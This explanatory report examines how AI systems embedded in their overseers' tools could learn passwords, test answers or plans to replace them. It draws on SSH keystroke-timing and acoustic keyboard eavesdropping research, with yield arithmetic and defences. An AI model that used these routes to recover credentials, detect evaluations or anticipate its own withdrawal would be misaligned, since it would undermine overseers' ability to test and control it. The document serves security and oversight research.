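# What deployed AI systems could infer about their overseers' secrets and intentions

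## What a side channel is and how its yield is measured

In computer security, a side channel is a by-product of some activity, such as the sound of a keyboard or the time between two key presses, that carries information nobody meant to send. Governments have worried about such leaks since the early Cold War, and academic work on them grew rapidly in the 1990s, nearly always with a human spy in mind. AI systems are a different kind of observer, and they now work inside the tools of their overseers, the people who test, grade, monitor or supervise them. Overseers have things they would rather keep from these systems, such as a password or the purpose of a test.

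Suppose an evaluator at a company that develops AI models types a password to reach the test server, then writes and runs a prompt meant to show whether a model will cheat. She leaves a comment telling a colleague that the score looks too good and asking for another run without the hint. While she works, an AI assistant is active in her editor and in the document where she comments. The assistant is an embedded model, an AI system that works inside the tools or records its overseers use.

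The scene is close to recorded practice. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports that staff used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tests that measure it, but did not think the risk significant for this model. In Anthropic's alignment assessment of its cybersecurity incidents (2026), Claude reviewed 9.2 million test transcripts that a first scan had flagged. Both jobs consist of reading text and code, so neither needs a microphone.

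### Three routes to a secret

*SoK*, a survey of acoustic leaks by Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), defines a side channel as accidental leakage through a medium that nobody designed for communication. For example, an evaluator typing her password can unintentionally reveal it to an observer through the sound of her keys, the timing between clicks, or her eye movements. A covert channel may use the same medium, but the leak is deliberate, as when an insider taps out a message in the rhythm of her typing.

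The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the term more narrowly. Its glossary entry *Side-Channel Attack* limits it to leakage from a cryptosystem, through timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic or acoustic emissions. Wang and colleagues object that this definition excludes every leak unrelated to breaking a cipher. The evaluator's keystrokes are one such leak, since typing encrypts nothing. They add that a side channel seldom reveals the secret itself. The recipient usually gets a noisy version, closer to metadata, and still has to infer the content.

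The prompt and the comment are not side channels by that definition, because the evaluator wrote both for a reader, in a medium meant for communication. A reader can still infer things she did not state, such as who she is or what the test is for. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since the chapter *Side Channels* in Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2020) also includes "social" side channels, including communication patterns that identify a person in a supposedly anonymous dataset. But the two routes need different defences, because an overseer can mute a microphone while she types a password but can hardly supervise a model without writing anything that it, or another model, will read.

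Direct exposure requires no inference. The password is in plain text in a configuration file or log that the assistant can open, or the answer key is in the same folder as the test. Making a secret harder to guess does not protect it in these cases. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* (2025) points out that keystroke-logging software works as well on long, complex passwords as on simple ones, and that people are more likely to write complex passwords down or store them somewhere unsafe. A rule that makes passwords harder to guess can therefore increase direct exposure.

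Espionage history suggests that direct access to files deserves attention before side channels. Anderson recounts that NATO governments spent billions of dollars a year shielding equipment against stray radio emissions, and that after the Cold War people began to realise that usually nobody had been listening. According to the Snowden papers, the main American targets of such listening were the UN missions in New York, and even there the Americans listened only to the handful of nations whose computers they could not compromise with malware. Spies did not bother with radio emissions when they could read the files directly, and an embedded model often starts with permission to read its overseers' files.

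### What an overseer may want to keep private

A credential is a password, key or token that grants access to a system. A guess at one has to be exactly right, and the login page confirms or rejects it at once. A guess at someone's identity can be useful without being exact, since an observer who narrows a thousand possible authors to ten has learned a good deal. Plans have no exact form, so a model could infer the important part, that its overseers meant to replace it, even if it got the month wrong.

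Test design covers what an evaluation measures, how it is scored and what its answers are. An answer key is like a credential, because each item is either right or wrong, while the purpose of a test is more like a plan. Evaluation awareness, meaning a model's ability to tell that it is being tested or its stated suspicion that it is, concerns a single yes-or-no fact.

A random password is a very different target from an intention. When each character is generated independently, knowing eleven characters doesn't help an observer guess the twelfth or correct a misheard key. *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards*, a master's thesis by Maurya (2026), found that using language models to correct a sound classifier's output raised the rate of complete recovery by 8 to 12 percentage points for human-like passwords, and by 2 to 3 points at most for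 random strings. Randomness only protects against guessing and correction, so an observer whose recording is clear enough to identify every key can recover a random string as easily as a word.

Intentions leave traces because carrying them out takes preparation. In Anderson's classic example, a rise in pizza deliveries to the Pentagon gave away a forthcoming military operation. In a subtler case he describes, a missing reminder disclosed a woman's confidential visit to a sexual health clinic. Her family doctor knew she was due for a smear test, but a British insurer didn't recall her for one because the clinic had already done it. An overseer who plans to withdraw a model might likewise book meetings, commission tests of a successor and stop assigning long projects to the old model. Hiding the meetings would do little to conceal the plan while the other traces remained. But each trace has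 innocent explanations, and a guess about someone's plans can't be confirmed by trying to log in, as a guessed password can.

### Entropy, and what counts as a correct guess

NIST's glossary entry *Entropy* describes entropy as the uncertainty an attacker faces about a secret's value, usually measured in bits. A value with n bits of entropy is as uncertain as an n-bit number drawn uniformly at random. If all N possibilities are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ N, so each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. A random four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, or about 13.3 bits of entropy. If a side channel reveals the first digit, 1,000 values remain, or about 10 bits, so the leak has yielded about 3.3 bits.

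This arithmetic doesn't work for secrets that people choose themselves, because some are far likelier than others. The general formula weights each possibility by its probability: H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Suppose half of all users pick the same password and the rest are spread evenly over about a million others. The formula gives 11 bits, but an attacker who tries the common password first succeeds on that guess half the time. NIST warns that entropy is hard to estimate for user-chosen passwords. For example, someone who wanted "password" but has to include a capital and a digit is quite likely to type "Password1".

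The value of a given number of bits also depends on how many guesses the target allows. Maurya estimated the human-like passwords in the thesis at 28 to 34 bits and the random strings at 52 to 92. Thirty-four bits is about 17 billion possibilities. An attacker with a stolen password database could try them all in seconds at many billions of guesses a second, the speed NIST assumes for such offline attacks. Trying them through a login page that limits the rate of attempts would take far too long.

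Researchers often report top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the right answer is among the k best guesses. Top-1 accuracy is ordinary accuracy. Any top-k figure needs to be compared with chance. If there are 36 possible keys, picking five at random will include the right one 14% of the time. For a whole sentence or password, the stricter measure is exact match, the share of sequences recovered without error, which Maurya calls "the metric that matters for password recovery". Edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn a guess into the correct text, suits prose better because a reader can tolerate a typo.

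Headlines usually give the accuracy per key. Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad reached 95% with a nearby phone, as the security research site SoS-VO reported in *New 'Deep Learning Attack' Deciphers Laptop Keystrokes with 95% Accuracy*. If errors are independent, the probability of getting all 12 characters of a password right at that accuracy is 0.95¹², or about 0.54, so the recovered password is wrong almost half the time. For 20 characters, the probability falls to 36%. To get all 12 characters right nine times in ten, a classifier would need about 99.1% accuracy per key.

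A wrong guess can still reveal most of the secret. On the same assumptions, 34% of attempts contain exactly one error. With 36 possible keys, the true password is then one of 420 strings that differ from the recovered one in a single place, so its entropy has fallen from 62 bits to fewer than nine. A limit on login attempts may still keep an attacker out, but the password itself now offers little protection.

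Multiplying per-key accuracies also assumes that errors are independent, which can be badly wrong for real recordings. In Maurya's tests, a classifier identified 81.3% of keys correctly and reproduced 42.6% of sentences without any error, before a language model processed the output. If errors at that rate were independent, only 8% of even 12-character strings would be fully correct, so the errors must have been concentrated in some of the sentences. Wrong guesses also tended to be close to the correct key, so they still narrowed the choice. The multiplication is useful for checking a headline figure, but not for predicting how much text will be recovered intact.

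Accuracy figures can also hide false positives, such as when software analyzing an audio recording mistakes a knock on the desk for a key press. A single extra character prevents an exact match. When Maurya inserted five spurious sounds per hundred keystrokes, accuracy per key fell from 81.3% to 71.2%.

False positives do more damage to guesses about intentions, because on most days there is nothing to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pizza orders jump before 95% of military operations and on 5% of other nights, and that one night in a hundred precedes an operation. An observer who raises the alarm at every jump will catch nearly all the operations, but only about 16% of the alarms will precede one.

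### Four questions for each case

Results in this field are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues found that acoustic studies often give too few experimental details, that many were controlled experiments in laboratories or similar settings, and that no standard framework exists for measuring the quality of a side channel. A percentage therefore counts as evidence about an embedded model only if it comes with some details of how it was obtained.

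The adversary in Maurya's thesis is a person who captures the signal with a concealed microphone, one to three metres from the typist. A success there shows that the sound contains the information, but it does not show whether an assistant that receives only finished text could recover any of it.

Yield also depends on the test conditions. According to SoS-VO, the 95% result comes from 36 keys on a MacBook Pro, each pressed 25 times in a row, which is not how people type. Changing the keyboard can affect the result more than any other part of the set-up. The four single-input models that Maurya tested lost between 37 and 41 percentage points on keyboards they had not been trained on.

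How much a result shows about deployed assistants also depends on which model made the inference. A purpose-built classifier, trained on labelled examples of the signal, shows what is recoverable in principle. A general-purpose model that recovers the same information from an ordinary request is much stronger evidence about deployed assistants, because it needs no preparation by a specialist. Some studies combine the two, as Maurya did by passing a specialised classifier's guesses to GPT-4 and smaller language models. These studies must report the gain from each part separately.

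The final question is what stopped the leak, which may be a defence, a noisy signal, missing access, or the fact that nobody tried. Wang and colleagues found that few papers examine countermeasures and that only a small portion of those test them empirically, so a proposed defence deserves less credit than one with a measured effect. It also matters whether anyone tried, since a channel can be available and go unused. Anderson cites a 2019 study by Joel Reardon and colleagues of 88,000 apps in the Google Play Store, which found that more than 12,000 had the means to observe other apps or system data through side channels, or to communicate in ways they should not, and that 61 did so.

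## Keystroke timing in encrypted remote sessions

An evaluator who types a password to reach a test server often uses SSH (Secure Shell), the standard tool for encrypted remote login. The encryption hides what she types from anyone watching the network, but not the size of each data packet or when it leaves her computer. *Timing Analysis of Keystrokes and Timing Attacks on SSH* (Song, Wagner and Tian, 2001) showed that packet sizes and timing can shorten the search for a password. The study remains a standard reference, and *Conformal Prediction for Offensive Security* (2026) uses it as its SSH example.

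### Two leaks in an encrypted channel

The first leak was packet size. SSH padded each message only to the next multiple of eight bytes, so an eavesdropper could tell roughly how much data it held. SSH sends the login password in a single packet, so the size of that packet revealed whether the password had at least seven characters.

The second leak occurs after login, when SSH sends each key press immediately in its own packet so that the remote machine can respond as the user types. The computer's own delay is negligible compared with the gap between key presses, so the timing of the packets matches the rhythm of the user's typing. If the user enters another password, for instance to switch to an administrator's account, SSH sends it one character at a time. In 2001, the password also stood out from the rest of the traffic. The server normally sent back each typed character for display,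 but it did not send back passwords, so a run of unanswered packets showed where a password was and how long it was.

### Why the gap between two keys is informative

Song and colleagues timed 142 pairs of keys, drawn from ten letters and five digits, and had the typist repeat each pair 30 to 40 times. They considered only touch typists. Pairs that use both hands took less than 150 milliseconds on average, because one hand can move while the other is still typing. Pairs that use a single finger took longer, and a letter and a digit on the same hand took longest. The times for "v" then "o", which takes two hands, hardly overlapped with those for "v" then "b", which takes one finger.

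Most pairs are much harder to tell apart. The times for each pair form roughly a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 30 milliseconds, and nearly all 142 curves overlap between 50 and 250 milliseconds. A pair chosen at random from the 142 has an entropy of log₂ 142, or about 7.1 bits. The information that an interval y gives about a pair q is the entropy before the observation minus the average entropy left after it, I(q; y) = H(q) − H(q | y). Song and colleagues estimated this at 1.2 bits. Long intervals reveal more, because few pairs take longer than 175 milliseconds. Adding digits to a password makes its timing more revealing, even though it makes the password harder to guess.

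Song and colleagues used a hidden Markov model, a statistical tool common in speech recognition, to infer passwords from the timing of key pairs. The model treats the key pairs as a hidden sequence and the intervals between keystrokes as observations, and it ranks whole strings by how well they fit the intervals. It assumes that each interval depends only on its own pair, and not on where earlier keys left the typist's hand. They acknowledged that this is sometimes false. Because the timing curves for different pairs overlap so much, the top-ranked string is usually wrong, so the useful measure is the real password's rank.

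### What a factor of 50 means

The main test used ten random eight-character passwords drawn from the same 15 keys. One person practised each password at length before typing it for the test. The model had learned from the same person's typing of key pairs, a total of between 4,300 and 5,700 timed repetitions. On average, the real password was 2.7% of the way down the model's list of candidates, and the median was about 1%. A search without timing information goes through half the possibilities on average, so the median corresponds to the paper's headline result of a search 50 times faster. The mean corresponds to a search about 19 times faster.

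A factor of 50 corresponds to about 5.6 bits (log₂ 50). A random password of eight lowercase letters has about 37.6 bits of entropy, and this leak would reduce that to about 32, equivalent to cutting the number of possibilities from 209 billion to about 4 billion. This estimate assumes that the result carries over from 15 keys to 26, which Song and colleagues expected but did not test.

The attack also yields only a ranked list of possible passwords. Eight characters from 15 keys allow 2.6 billion passwords, and even 1% of that is 26 million guesses. The attacker therefore has to test them offline, for instance against a stolen password file. Song and colleagues calculated that a PC of the time would need 65 days to find a password of eight random lowercase letters and digits, or 1.3 days with the timing information. Timing information helps less now, because a computer making ten billion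 guesses a second can try every such password in under five minutes without it.

A second experiment tested whether the attacker needs the victim's typing data. Four people typed five passwords of six to eight characters, and the model learned from only two of those people. The median position was just under 3% when the model had learned from the person typing, and just under 5% when it had learned from somebody else. The second median is still about ten times better than chance, but the results behind it ranged from 0.1% to 62%, and 62% is worse than having no timing information.

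### The dispute over practicality

A week after the conference, Lemos (2001) reported in *Security firm discounts password threat* that SSH Communications Security, a Helsinki company that sold SSH software, had called the problem "theoretical". Song conceded to Lemos that the technique was less useful for breaking into a server, because the login password travels in one packet.

*Analysis of the Feasibility of Keystroke Timing Attacks Over SSH Connections*, a student project at the University of Virginia (Hogye, Hughes and colleagues, 2001), preserves the company's longer statement. According to the company, an attacker would need reference timings from the particular user and about 120 terabytes of memory for a realistic eight-character password, and would have to guess where in the session the password began. Even a successful attack would shorten the password by only about one character.

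The last claim is roughly right, since a random character from a full keyboard carries about 6.6 bits. The claim about reference timings is weaker, because the experiment with four typists had already shown that another person's data often works. It is also doubtful that the memory figure is a barrier, since Song and colleagues had split long passwords into short segments partly to save memory.

Hogye and colleagues also tested whether an eavesdropper could tell where a password began and whether the network preserved the timing between keystrokes, two other conditions for the attack. They could easily see where a password began on an older server, but not on two newer ones, because those sent dummy replies during password entry. For network delay, Song and colleagues had relied on figures from 1993, which put the variation below 10 milliseconds in many cases. Hogye and colleagues measured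 a standard deviation of about 48 milliseconds, more than the natural variation in typing a single key pair, and concluded that any significant traffic would hide the timing differences.

Network noise is a good objection to an attack on one recording, but people type the same password many times. If the delays are independent, averaging 50 recordings would reduce 48 milliseconds of noise to about seven. An observer on the typist's own machine, where an embedded model would usually be, would avoid network noise altogether. But workplace AI tools may not receive keystroke timing.

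In 2009, Zhang and Wang's *Peeping Tom in the Neighborhood* tested password guessing from both single and repeated recordings of keystroke timings. On shared Linux computers, one user's program could use publicly readable system information to time another user's keystrokes to within about a millisecond. Using the 2001 algorithm on single recordings of three random passwords, Zhang and Wang had to search 6.6% to 7.8% of the possible passwords. This was about seven times better than chance, far less than the factor of 50 reported in 2001. Combining 50 recordings of the same password reduced the search to between 0.05% and 0.39%. Zhang and Wang describe this as a 250- to 2,000-fold gain, but they compare it with searching the entire list. Measured the same way as the 2001 factor of 50, the gain is about 130- to 1,000-fold.

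### From random passwords to ordinary typing

Ordinary text has less entropy than a random password, which should make it easier to infer. Zhang and Wang tested 39 English words of three to five letters. The correct word was among the top ten guesses almost 40% of the time and among the top 50 in 86% of cases. Some of that success must come from word frequencies alone, because they drew the test words according to how common they are and gave the model the same frequencies.

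Their subject was also typing for an experiment. *Keystroke Timing Attacks in a Free-Text Environment* (Pereyda, 2014) used recordings of people writing freely and reported the first successful prediction from such data, along with several difficulties particular to it. The experiment concerned where one word ends and the next begins, not what the words were. Timing doesn't help with every short secret either. *PILOT* (2019) describes an earlier study by the same researchers, in which the timing of on-screen feedback improved guesses at passwords but not at PINs.

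Researchers have since applied the method to other sources of timing. *USBSnoop* (2025) recovered keystroke intervals from congestion on a computer's USB connection and used the same kind of model, this time with all 26 letters. It reports better recovery than earlier attacks on equally large sets of passwords. The passwords came from a list of 7,658 common ones, so they had at most 12.9 bits of entropy before the attack. A 50-fold gain would narrow that list to about 150 candidates.

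An overseer's routine commands may be more exposed than their passwords, since many people type the same few commands. The bachelor's project *SSHniff* (2024) recorded a small group of colleagues and friends typing common commands over SSH, and it could consistently identify some of the commands from the typing rhythm. One matching method returned the right command, or a correct fragment of it, in six of eight published examples. However, the method chose from a prepared list, and the student stressed that the dataset was smaller than he had hoped.

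Timing can also help an attacker interpret other signals. In *Et Tu, MacBook?* (2026), a program without special permissions used key-press times to split the laptop's motion-sensor readings into separate keystrokes, then identified the keys from their vibrations. Very fast typing made this harder because the vibrations of consecutive keystrokes overlapped. For one fast typist, correction by a language model raised the share of wrong characters from 10% to 11.5%. The attacks that used timing alone relied on statistical models or matching methods built from labelled recordings. None of them shows that a general-purpose language model could do the same with a list of intervals between key presses.

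### Hiding the rhythm

Song and colleagues recommended sending packets at a constant rate, whether or not the user had pressed a key. One packet every 50 milliseconds would use 1,280 bytes a second, which even a modem could carry. They rejected delaying each packet by a random amount, up to half a second, because an eavesdropper who recorded 50 logins could average out most of the noise.

OpenSSH, the widely used free version of SSH, took 22 years to adopt something similar. Since 2001 it had sent fake replies during password entry, which hid where the password was but not the rhythm of the typing. In August, Rapier (2023) asked the developers' mailing list, in *Packet Timing and Data Leaks*, which part of the code dealt with the timing problem. Marek (2023) replied in the same thread that the 2001 estimate of 5.7 bits should still hold, and suggested pasting passwords from a password manager,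 which leaves no typing rhythm to measure.

Two months later, OpenSSH's *release 9.5* (2023) introduced keystroke-timing obfuscation. While the user types, the program sends packets at fixed intervals, 20 milliseconds by default, then sends fake keystrokes for a random time after the last real one. A developer of the privacy-focused operating system Whonix had already objected, in *Privacy improving suggestions for ObscureKeystrokeTiming* (2023), that no two computer clocks run at exactly the same speed, so a perfectly regular stream might help an observer recognise a particular machine.

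The larger problem was that the defence did not work. OpenSSH's *release 9.8* (2024) disclosed that a logic error in versions 9.5 to 9.7 let an observer pick out the real keystrokes when both ends of the connection ran recent software. Philippos Giavridis found the error, and Jacky Wei En Kung, Daniel Hugenroth and Alastair Beresford at the University of Cambridge found it independently. The Cambridge researchers also discovered that the error had disabled the older protection, the fake replies during password entry, which made passwords easier to find for almost nine months.

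OpenSSH described the exposed timing as "fairly limited", because an observer could place each key press only to the nearest 20 milliseconds. By the 2001 figures, this limit makes little difference, since rounding of this size would increase the natural spread in a key pair's timing only from 30 milliseconds to about 31. Version 9.8 fixed the error in July 2024, but no one seems to have published a measurement of how much the repaired version still leaks.

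### Recognising the typist

Typing rhythm also differs between people, which makes it harder for an attacker to recover the text but easier to identify who is typing. In the peer-reviewed study *Network Detection of Interactive SSH Impostors Using Deep Learning*, Piet, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used these differences to try to catch intruders who log in with stolen credentials. Earlier attempts to detect such intruders from network traffic had involved between 4 and 20 people. This study used several years of real SSH traffic at a large research institute, with about 4,000 users and more than 600,000 interactive sessions.

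Their neural network receives the timing and approximate size of the packets and a username, and checks whether the session fits that user. Trained on about an hour of typing per person, it detected 99.2% of the impostor sessions the researchers had inserted, with about nine false alarms a day for the whole institute. Trained on four minutes of typing per person, it detected 94%, and false alarms rose to about 30 a day. It could produce a first result after eight keystrokes.

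Checking a claimed identity is easier than naming an unknown typist. A test that wrongly matched 1% of strangers would produce about 40 false matches in a population of 4,000, but usually none in an evaluation team of ten. An observer with labelled recordings of each team member might therefore well tell them apart. Obfuscation that hid the intervals between keystrokes would remove most of the information such an observer relies on.

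There is much less evidence that keystroke timing reveals a typist's mood. Piet and colleagues cite earlier work that inferred gender and emotion from keystrokes, but give neither sample sizes nor accuracy. Most research on recognising people by their typing has also used records of which keys they pressed and how long they held each one down. SSH packets contain neither in readable form, so success with a full keystroke log would not show that an eavesdropper could tell from packet timing whether an evaluator was tired or annoyed.

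## Recovering typed text from keyboard sound

The rhythm of typing narrows the search for a password but seldom identifies a key. Sound identifies keys better because each one makes a slightly different noise, which a phone on the same desk can pick up. *A Practical Deep Learning-Based Acoustic Side Channel Attack on Keyboards* (Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad, 2023) notes that British spies listened to cipher machines in the Egyptian embassy in the 1950s. The first well-known academic acoustic attack on a keyboard dates from 2004.

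### Why keys sound different

A key press makes several sounds in quick succession. The switch under the key gives way, the key hits the bottom of its travel, and when the finger lifts, the key returns with a second, softer click. Maurya explains that these small impacts make the laptop's case vibrate in a way that depends on where the key sits, so neighbouring keys sound more alike than keys at opposite ends of the keyboard. On any one machine, the same key makes much the same sound each time, so a classifier trained on enough labelled examples can match a new sound to the key whose sound it most resembles.

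Maurya describes a recording as x = h ∗ s, where s is the sound of the key press itself and h is the effect of everything that alters it on the way, including the switch, the case, the room and the microphone. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, the operation that describes how a room's echo spreads out the sound of a hand clap. The identity of the key is in s, but a microphone captures only x. As long as h stays the same, a classifier doesn't need to separate s from h and can learn how each key sounds on one laptop in one room. On a different laptop h changes, and much of what the classifier learned no longer applies.

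### One laptop in 2023

Harrison and colleagues used a single 16-inch MacBook Pro and placed an iPhone on a folded cloth 17 centimetres away. The cloth absorbed some of the desk's vibration. They held back 180 of 900 key presses to test the classifier, which identified 95% of them correctly. Five of the nine errors were off by a single key. On a second set of presses, recorded through the video-call program Zoom, accuracy was 93%.

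Both figures come from tests on the same keyboard used to train the classifier. The researchers randomly split each key's run of 25 presses between training and testing, so the classifier had usually been trained on a press of the same key recorded moments before or after the one it had to identify.

The Zoom result is also weaker evidence about remote eavesdropping than it seems. The typist was the only participant in the meeting, and Zoom saved the audio on the typist's computer, so the sound went through Zoom's processing but never reached another participant. The researchers set noise suppression to its lowest level because they could not turn it off. The software also relied on the known number of key presses to separate them.

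Harrison and colleagues argued that the attack might transfer easily between laptops of the same model, because they have the same keyboard, but the researchers tested only one laptop. Such transfer is plausible, and it would matter to an employer that issues everyone the same machine.

### What noise does, and what a language model repairs

Two 2025 papers reused these recordings: *Improving Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards Using Transformers and Large Language Models* (Park, Ayati and Cai) and *Making Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Noisy Keyboards Viable* (Ayati, Park and colleagues). Both applied newer image-recognition models to spectrograms, which are pictures of how a sound's frequencies change over time. The best runs reached 100% accuracy on the phone recordings and 98.9% on the Zoom recordings, but averages are more informative. A retuned version of the 2023 model averaged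 between 96% and 97% over five runs, little better than the original. One of the newer models averaged 57% on the Zoom recordings, even though its best run reached 97%.

In the more important experiment, Ayati and colleagues added artificial hiss at three levels, chosen to leave about 95%, 85% and 70% of characters correct, and tested 1,000 English sentences. Software assembled these sentences from recordings of single key presses. The recordings did not include spaces, so the researchers assumed that spaces would be recognised as reliably as letters.

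They scored the results with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 1 of how many words and short runs of words match the original. At the middle noise level, the raw output from the phone recordings scored 0.078 even though most of the characters were right, because a single wrong character stops a word from matching. If 85% of characters survive and errors are independent, 44% of five-letter words come through intact, but only 4% of runs of four such words do. Language models are good at repairing small typos like these, and GPT-4o raised the score to 0.916. At the highest noise level it raised the score from 0.021 to only 0.638, so by then a good deal of the text was beyond repair.

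The repair doesn't need a large model. A three-billion-parameter version of Llama, specialised for the task, scored within 0.02 of GPT-4o at every noise level on the phone recordings. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added the noise to the spectrograms instead of the sound. At the middle noise level, GPT-4o raised the score from 0.090 to 0.943.

Steady hiss is a poor substitute for the background noise of a real room. Okada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming Keystroke Noise to Text*, played noise through a loudspeaker while someone typed, and recorded the typing with a contact microphone three metres along the same desk. They scored the recovered text from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.9 means roughly one edit for every ten characters. The score stayed at 0.97 or above with hiss at 60 decibels, about the level of ordinary conversation, but fell below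 0.4 with a babble of voices at the same volume. The 2025 results therefore show that a language model can repair scattered errors, but they are weak evidence of how much text could be recovered in an office where people are talking.

### Keyboards the model has not heard

To find out how much the keyboard matters, Maurya, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) needed recordings from many machines. Their paper, *DECKER*, presents HEAR, a dataset of more than 10,000 labelled keystrokes from 53 people on 37 laptop keyboards, recorded in libraries, offices and cafés. According to the paper, most earlier datasets covered a single keyboard in a single environment, with little variety among the typists.

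The table gives the share of keys that each system in the thesis identified correctly. The first four systems are standard models. CoAtNet belongs to the same family as the model in the 2023 study, and DECKER is Maurya's own system.

| System | Known keyboards | Unseen keyboards |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 (spectrograms) | 88.5% | 47.9% |
| CoAtNet-S (spectrograms) | 90.7% | 49.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 (sound) | 92.4% | 51.8% |
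| ECAPA-TDNN (sound) | 95.3% | 58.1% |
| Best combination of a sound and a spectrogram model | 97.3% | 66.2% |
| DECKER | 98.9% | 81.3% |

The standard models had learned more about particular keyboards than about keys. They identified about half of the keys correctly, which is well above the few per cent at most expected from random guessing but far below the headline figures. Combining two models helped only a little, because both had learned the same irrelevant detail.

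DECKER tries to remove the keyboard's own colouring, the h in the formula, before it identifies the key. To test this, Maurya trained a separate classifier to identify the keyboard from DECKER's internal data. The classifier was right 94.2% of the time without the main step that removes the colouring and 21.7% of the time with it. The step also raised DECKER's accuracy on unseen keyboards from 63.7% to 81.3%. Some colouring remains, because the classifier still did better than chance, which would be about 2.7% if it was choosing among all 37 keyboards, and DECKER still loses nearly 18 points on a keyboard it has not heard.

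Okada and colleagues avoided the problem with a method that needs no labelled recordings from any keyboard. It groups similar sounds and uses the patterns of English to work out which letter each group stands for, as in solving a substitution cipher. They tested it on four laptops with three business-style emails of about 430 characters each, recording the sound with an iPhone beside the machine.

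After 150 keystrokes, the recovered text scored 0.941 on average, or about six edits per hundred characters. After 100 it scored only 0.442, so a one-line message was too short for the method, but a short paragraph was enough. Two older methods, given the same recordings and the same language model to correct their output, scored 0.397 and 0.311 at 150 keystrokes. Earlier studies of unlabelled recordings therefore probably underestimated how much information the sound carries.

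An unfamiliar keyboard therefore gives ordinary English prose little protection. But the method required a person to identify one press of the space bar by ear, and allowed them to correct the detected keystrokes by hand. It also needs keystroke sounds not to overlap. Across the three harder recording settings, the typical gap between keystrokes was 325 milliseconds, or about 37 words a minute, which is slower than many people who write for a living type.

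In one test recording, an extended version also found all 23 presses of the backspace key, with three false alarms, and all 12 presses of Shift. A recording of typing therefore contains text that the typist deleted before anyone could read it. The deleted characters in this test were only typos, but an evaluator might also delete a candid remark about a model before posting a milder one.

### Where a language model stops helping

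On unseen keyboards, the language model GPT-2 Small raised DECKER's share of error-free sentences from 42.6% to 58.7%, and GPT-4 raised it to 72.8%. GPT-2 Small, which is very modest by current standards and can run on a laptop, thus achieved more than half of GPT-4's improvement.

The correction works because the mistakes are mostly small. In an example from Ayati and colleagues, "attwnded", the classifier mistook "e" for the neighbouring "w", and only one English word fits. In Maurya's system, the language model can choose only among the five keys that the acoustic model rated most likely, which stops it from inventing text that doesn't fit the sound. On unseen keyboards, the right key was among those five 95.7% of the time.

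Across all the sentences, GPT-4's corrected text differed from the original by an average of about four edits per hundred characters. Nearly three-quarters of the sentences were perfect, so the rest must have averaged about 15 edits per hundred characters. Language models also tend to write fluently even when they are wrong, so an eavesdropper may find it hard to tell which sentences are accurate.

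Context helps least with details it can't determine, such as exact numbers. "Rerun it with 40 samples" and "rerun it with 50 samples" are equally good English, and 4 and 5 are neighbouring keys. In this respect, a number in an evaluator's comment is more like a random password than like the words around it.

The limit is clearest for passwords. In Maurya's tests, the gain was 8 to 12 percentage points for human-like passwords but at most 2 or 3 for random strings. A separate system in the thesis, which works on audio from video calls, gave a similar result. More help from a language model reduced its character error rate to 8.1% on structured text, but only from 31.2% to 27.9% on random strings.

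Passphrases, made of several ordinary words, fall somewhere in between. Ayati and colleagues conclude that language models have made them unreliable. Their experiment used full sentences and no passphrases, but the conclusion is reasonable, because a listener who has most of the letters in a dictionary word can often fill in the rest. This applies even to passphrases that are hard to guess, such as six words drawn at random from a list of 7,776, which have about 78 bits of entropy.

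### From the test to the café

Maurya concludes that acoustic eavesdropping is "a credible real-world threat", within reach of a stranger at the next table with a microphone and an ordinary laptop. The claim about the laptop is well supported, since DECKER needs about two milliseconds per keystroke. The rest is less certain, partly for reasons given in the thesis's chapter on limitations.

First, DECKER did not have to find the keystrokes in the audio. The software that collected the recordings logged the time of each press, and the main tests used individual key sounds that the software had already cut out. An eavesdropper has only a continuous recording. When Maurya shifted the logged times by up to 30 milliseconds, exact sentence recovery with a mid-sized language model fell from 62.1% to 52.0%. The call-audio system does work on continuous recordings, and it got 27.5% of characters wrong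 on unfamiliar keyboards and call services.

The chapter also acknowledges that some results assume a standard text. Every participant typed the same paragraph, which opens with "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and continues with another famous sentence that uses the whole alphabet. Both sentences appear many times in language models' training data. If the test sentences came from this paragraph, part of GPT-4's success was due to memorization. The shared text may also have helped the acoustic model. Each sample runs for 200 milliseconds after the key press, which is long enough to include a fast typist's next keystroke, and the next key was the same for everyone.

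A third difficulty, not listed among the stated limitations, is that the main tests changed only one condition at a time. DECKER identified 81.3% of keys on new keyboards, 82.7% from new typists, 78.9% in noisier places and 74.6% through different recording devices. The stranger in the café would face all of these changes at once. The thesis comes closest to that situation in its tests on call audio, where both the people and the keyboards were new. In those tests, the best of six speech-recognition and speaker-recognition models identified 50.9% of keys. None of the six was DECKER, so the conditions don't explain the whole difference from 81.3%, but the result suggests that accuracy may fall further when several conditions change together.

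Okada and colleagues provide the stronger evidence for recovering prose. They started from continuous recordings of whole emails, without a log of the key presses, and their method worked on all four laptops. The evidence for recovering a password typed on an unfamiliar keyboard comes mainly from Maurya's work, with the reservations above.

The general-purpose language models in these studies only corrected text. No experiment gave one the keyboard sound and asked what someone had typed, although a meeting assistant that receives call audio would have that sound.

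### Defences

As with keystroke timing, the surest way to protect a password is to avoid typing it by using a password manager or a fingerprint reader. Two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, limits the damage if someone recovers the password from the sound. Harrison and colleagues recommend it, but note that none of these measures protects anything else that people type. A password manager may also have a master password, which its owner has to type occasionally.

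When a password must be typed, making it random removes most of the help a language model can give in recovering it. With its error rate of 27.9%, the call-audio system would recover a random 12-character password about 2% of the time, if errors are independent. The success rate would be higher with a clearer recording from a nearby phone.

Harrison and colleagues also advised mixing capitals and small letters, because no study they knew of had detected the sound of a typist releasing the Shift key. Okada and colleagues have since detected all 12 releases in their test recording. But the typed text was English prose, where context helps to show which letters are capitals, so mixed case may still give a random password some protection.

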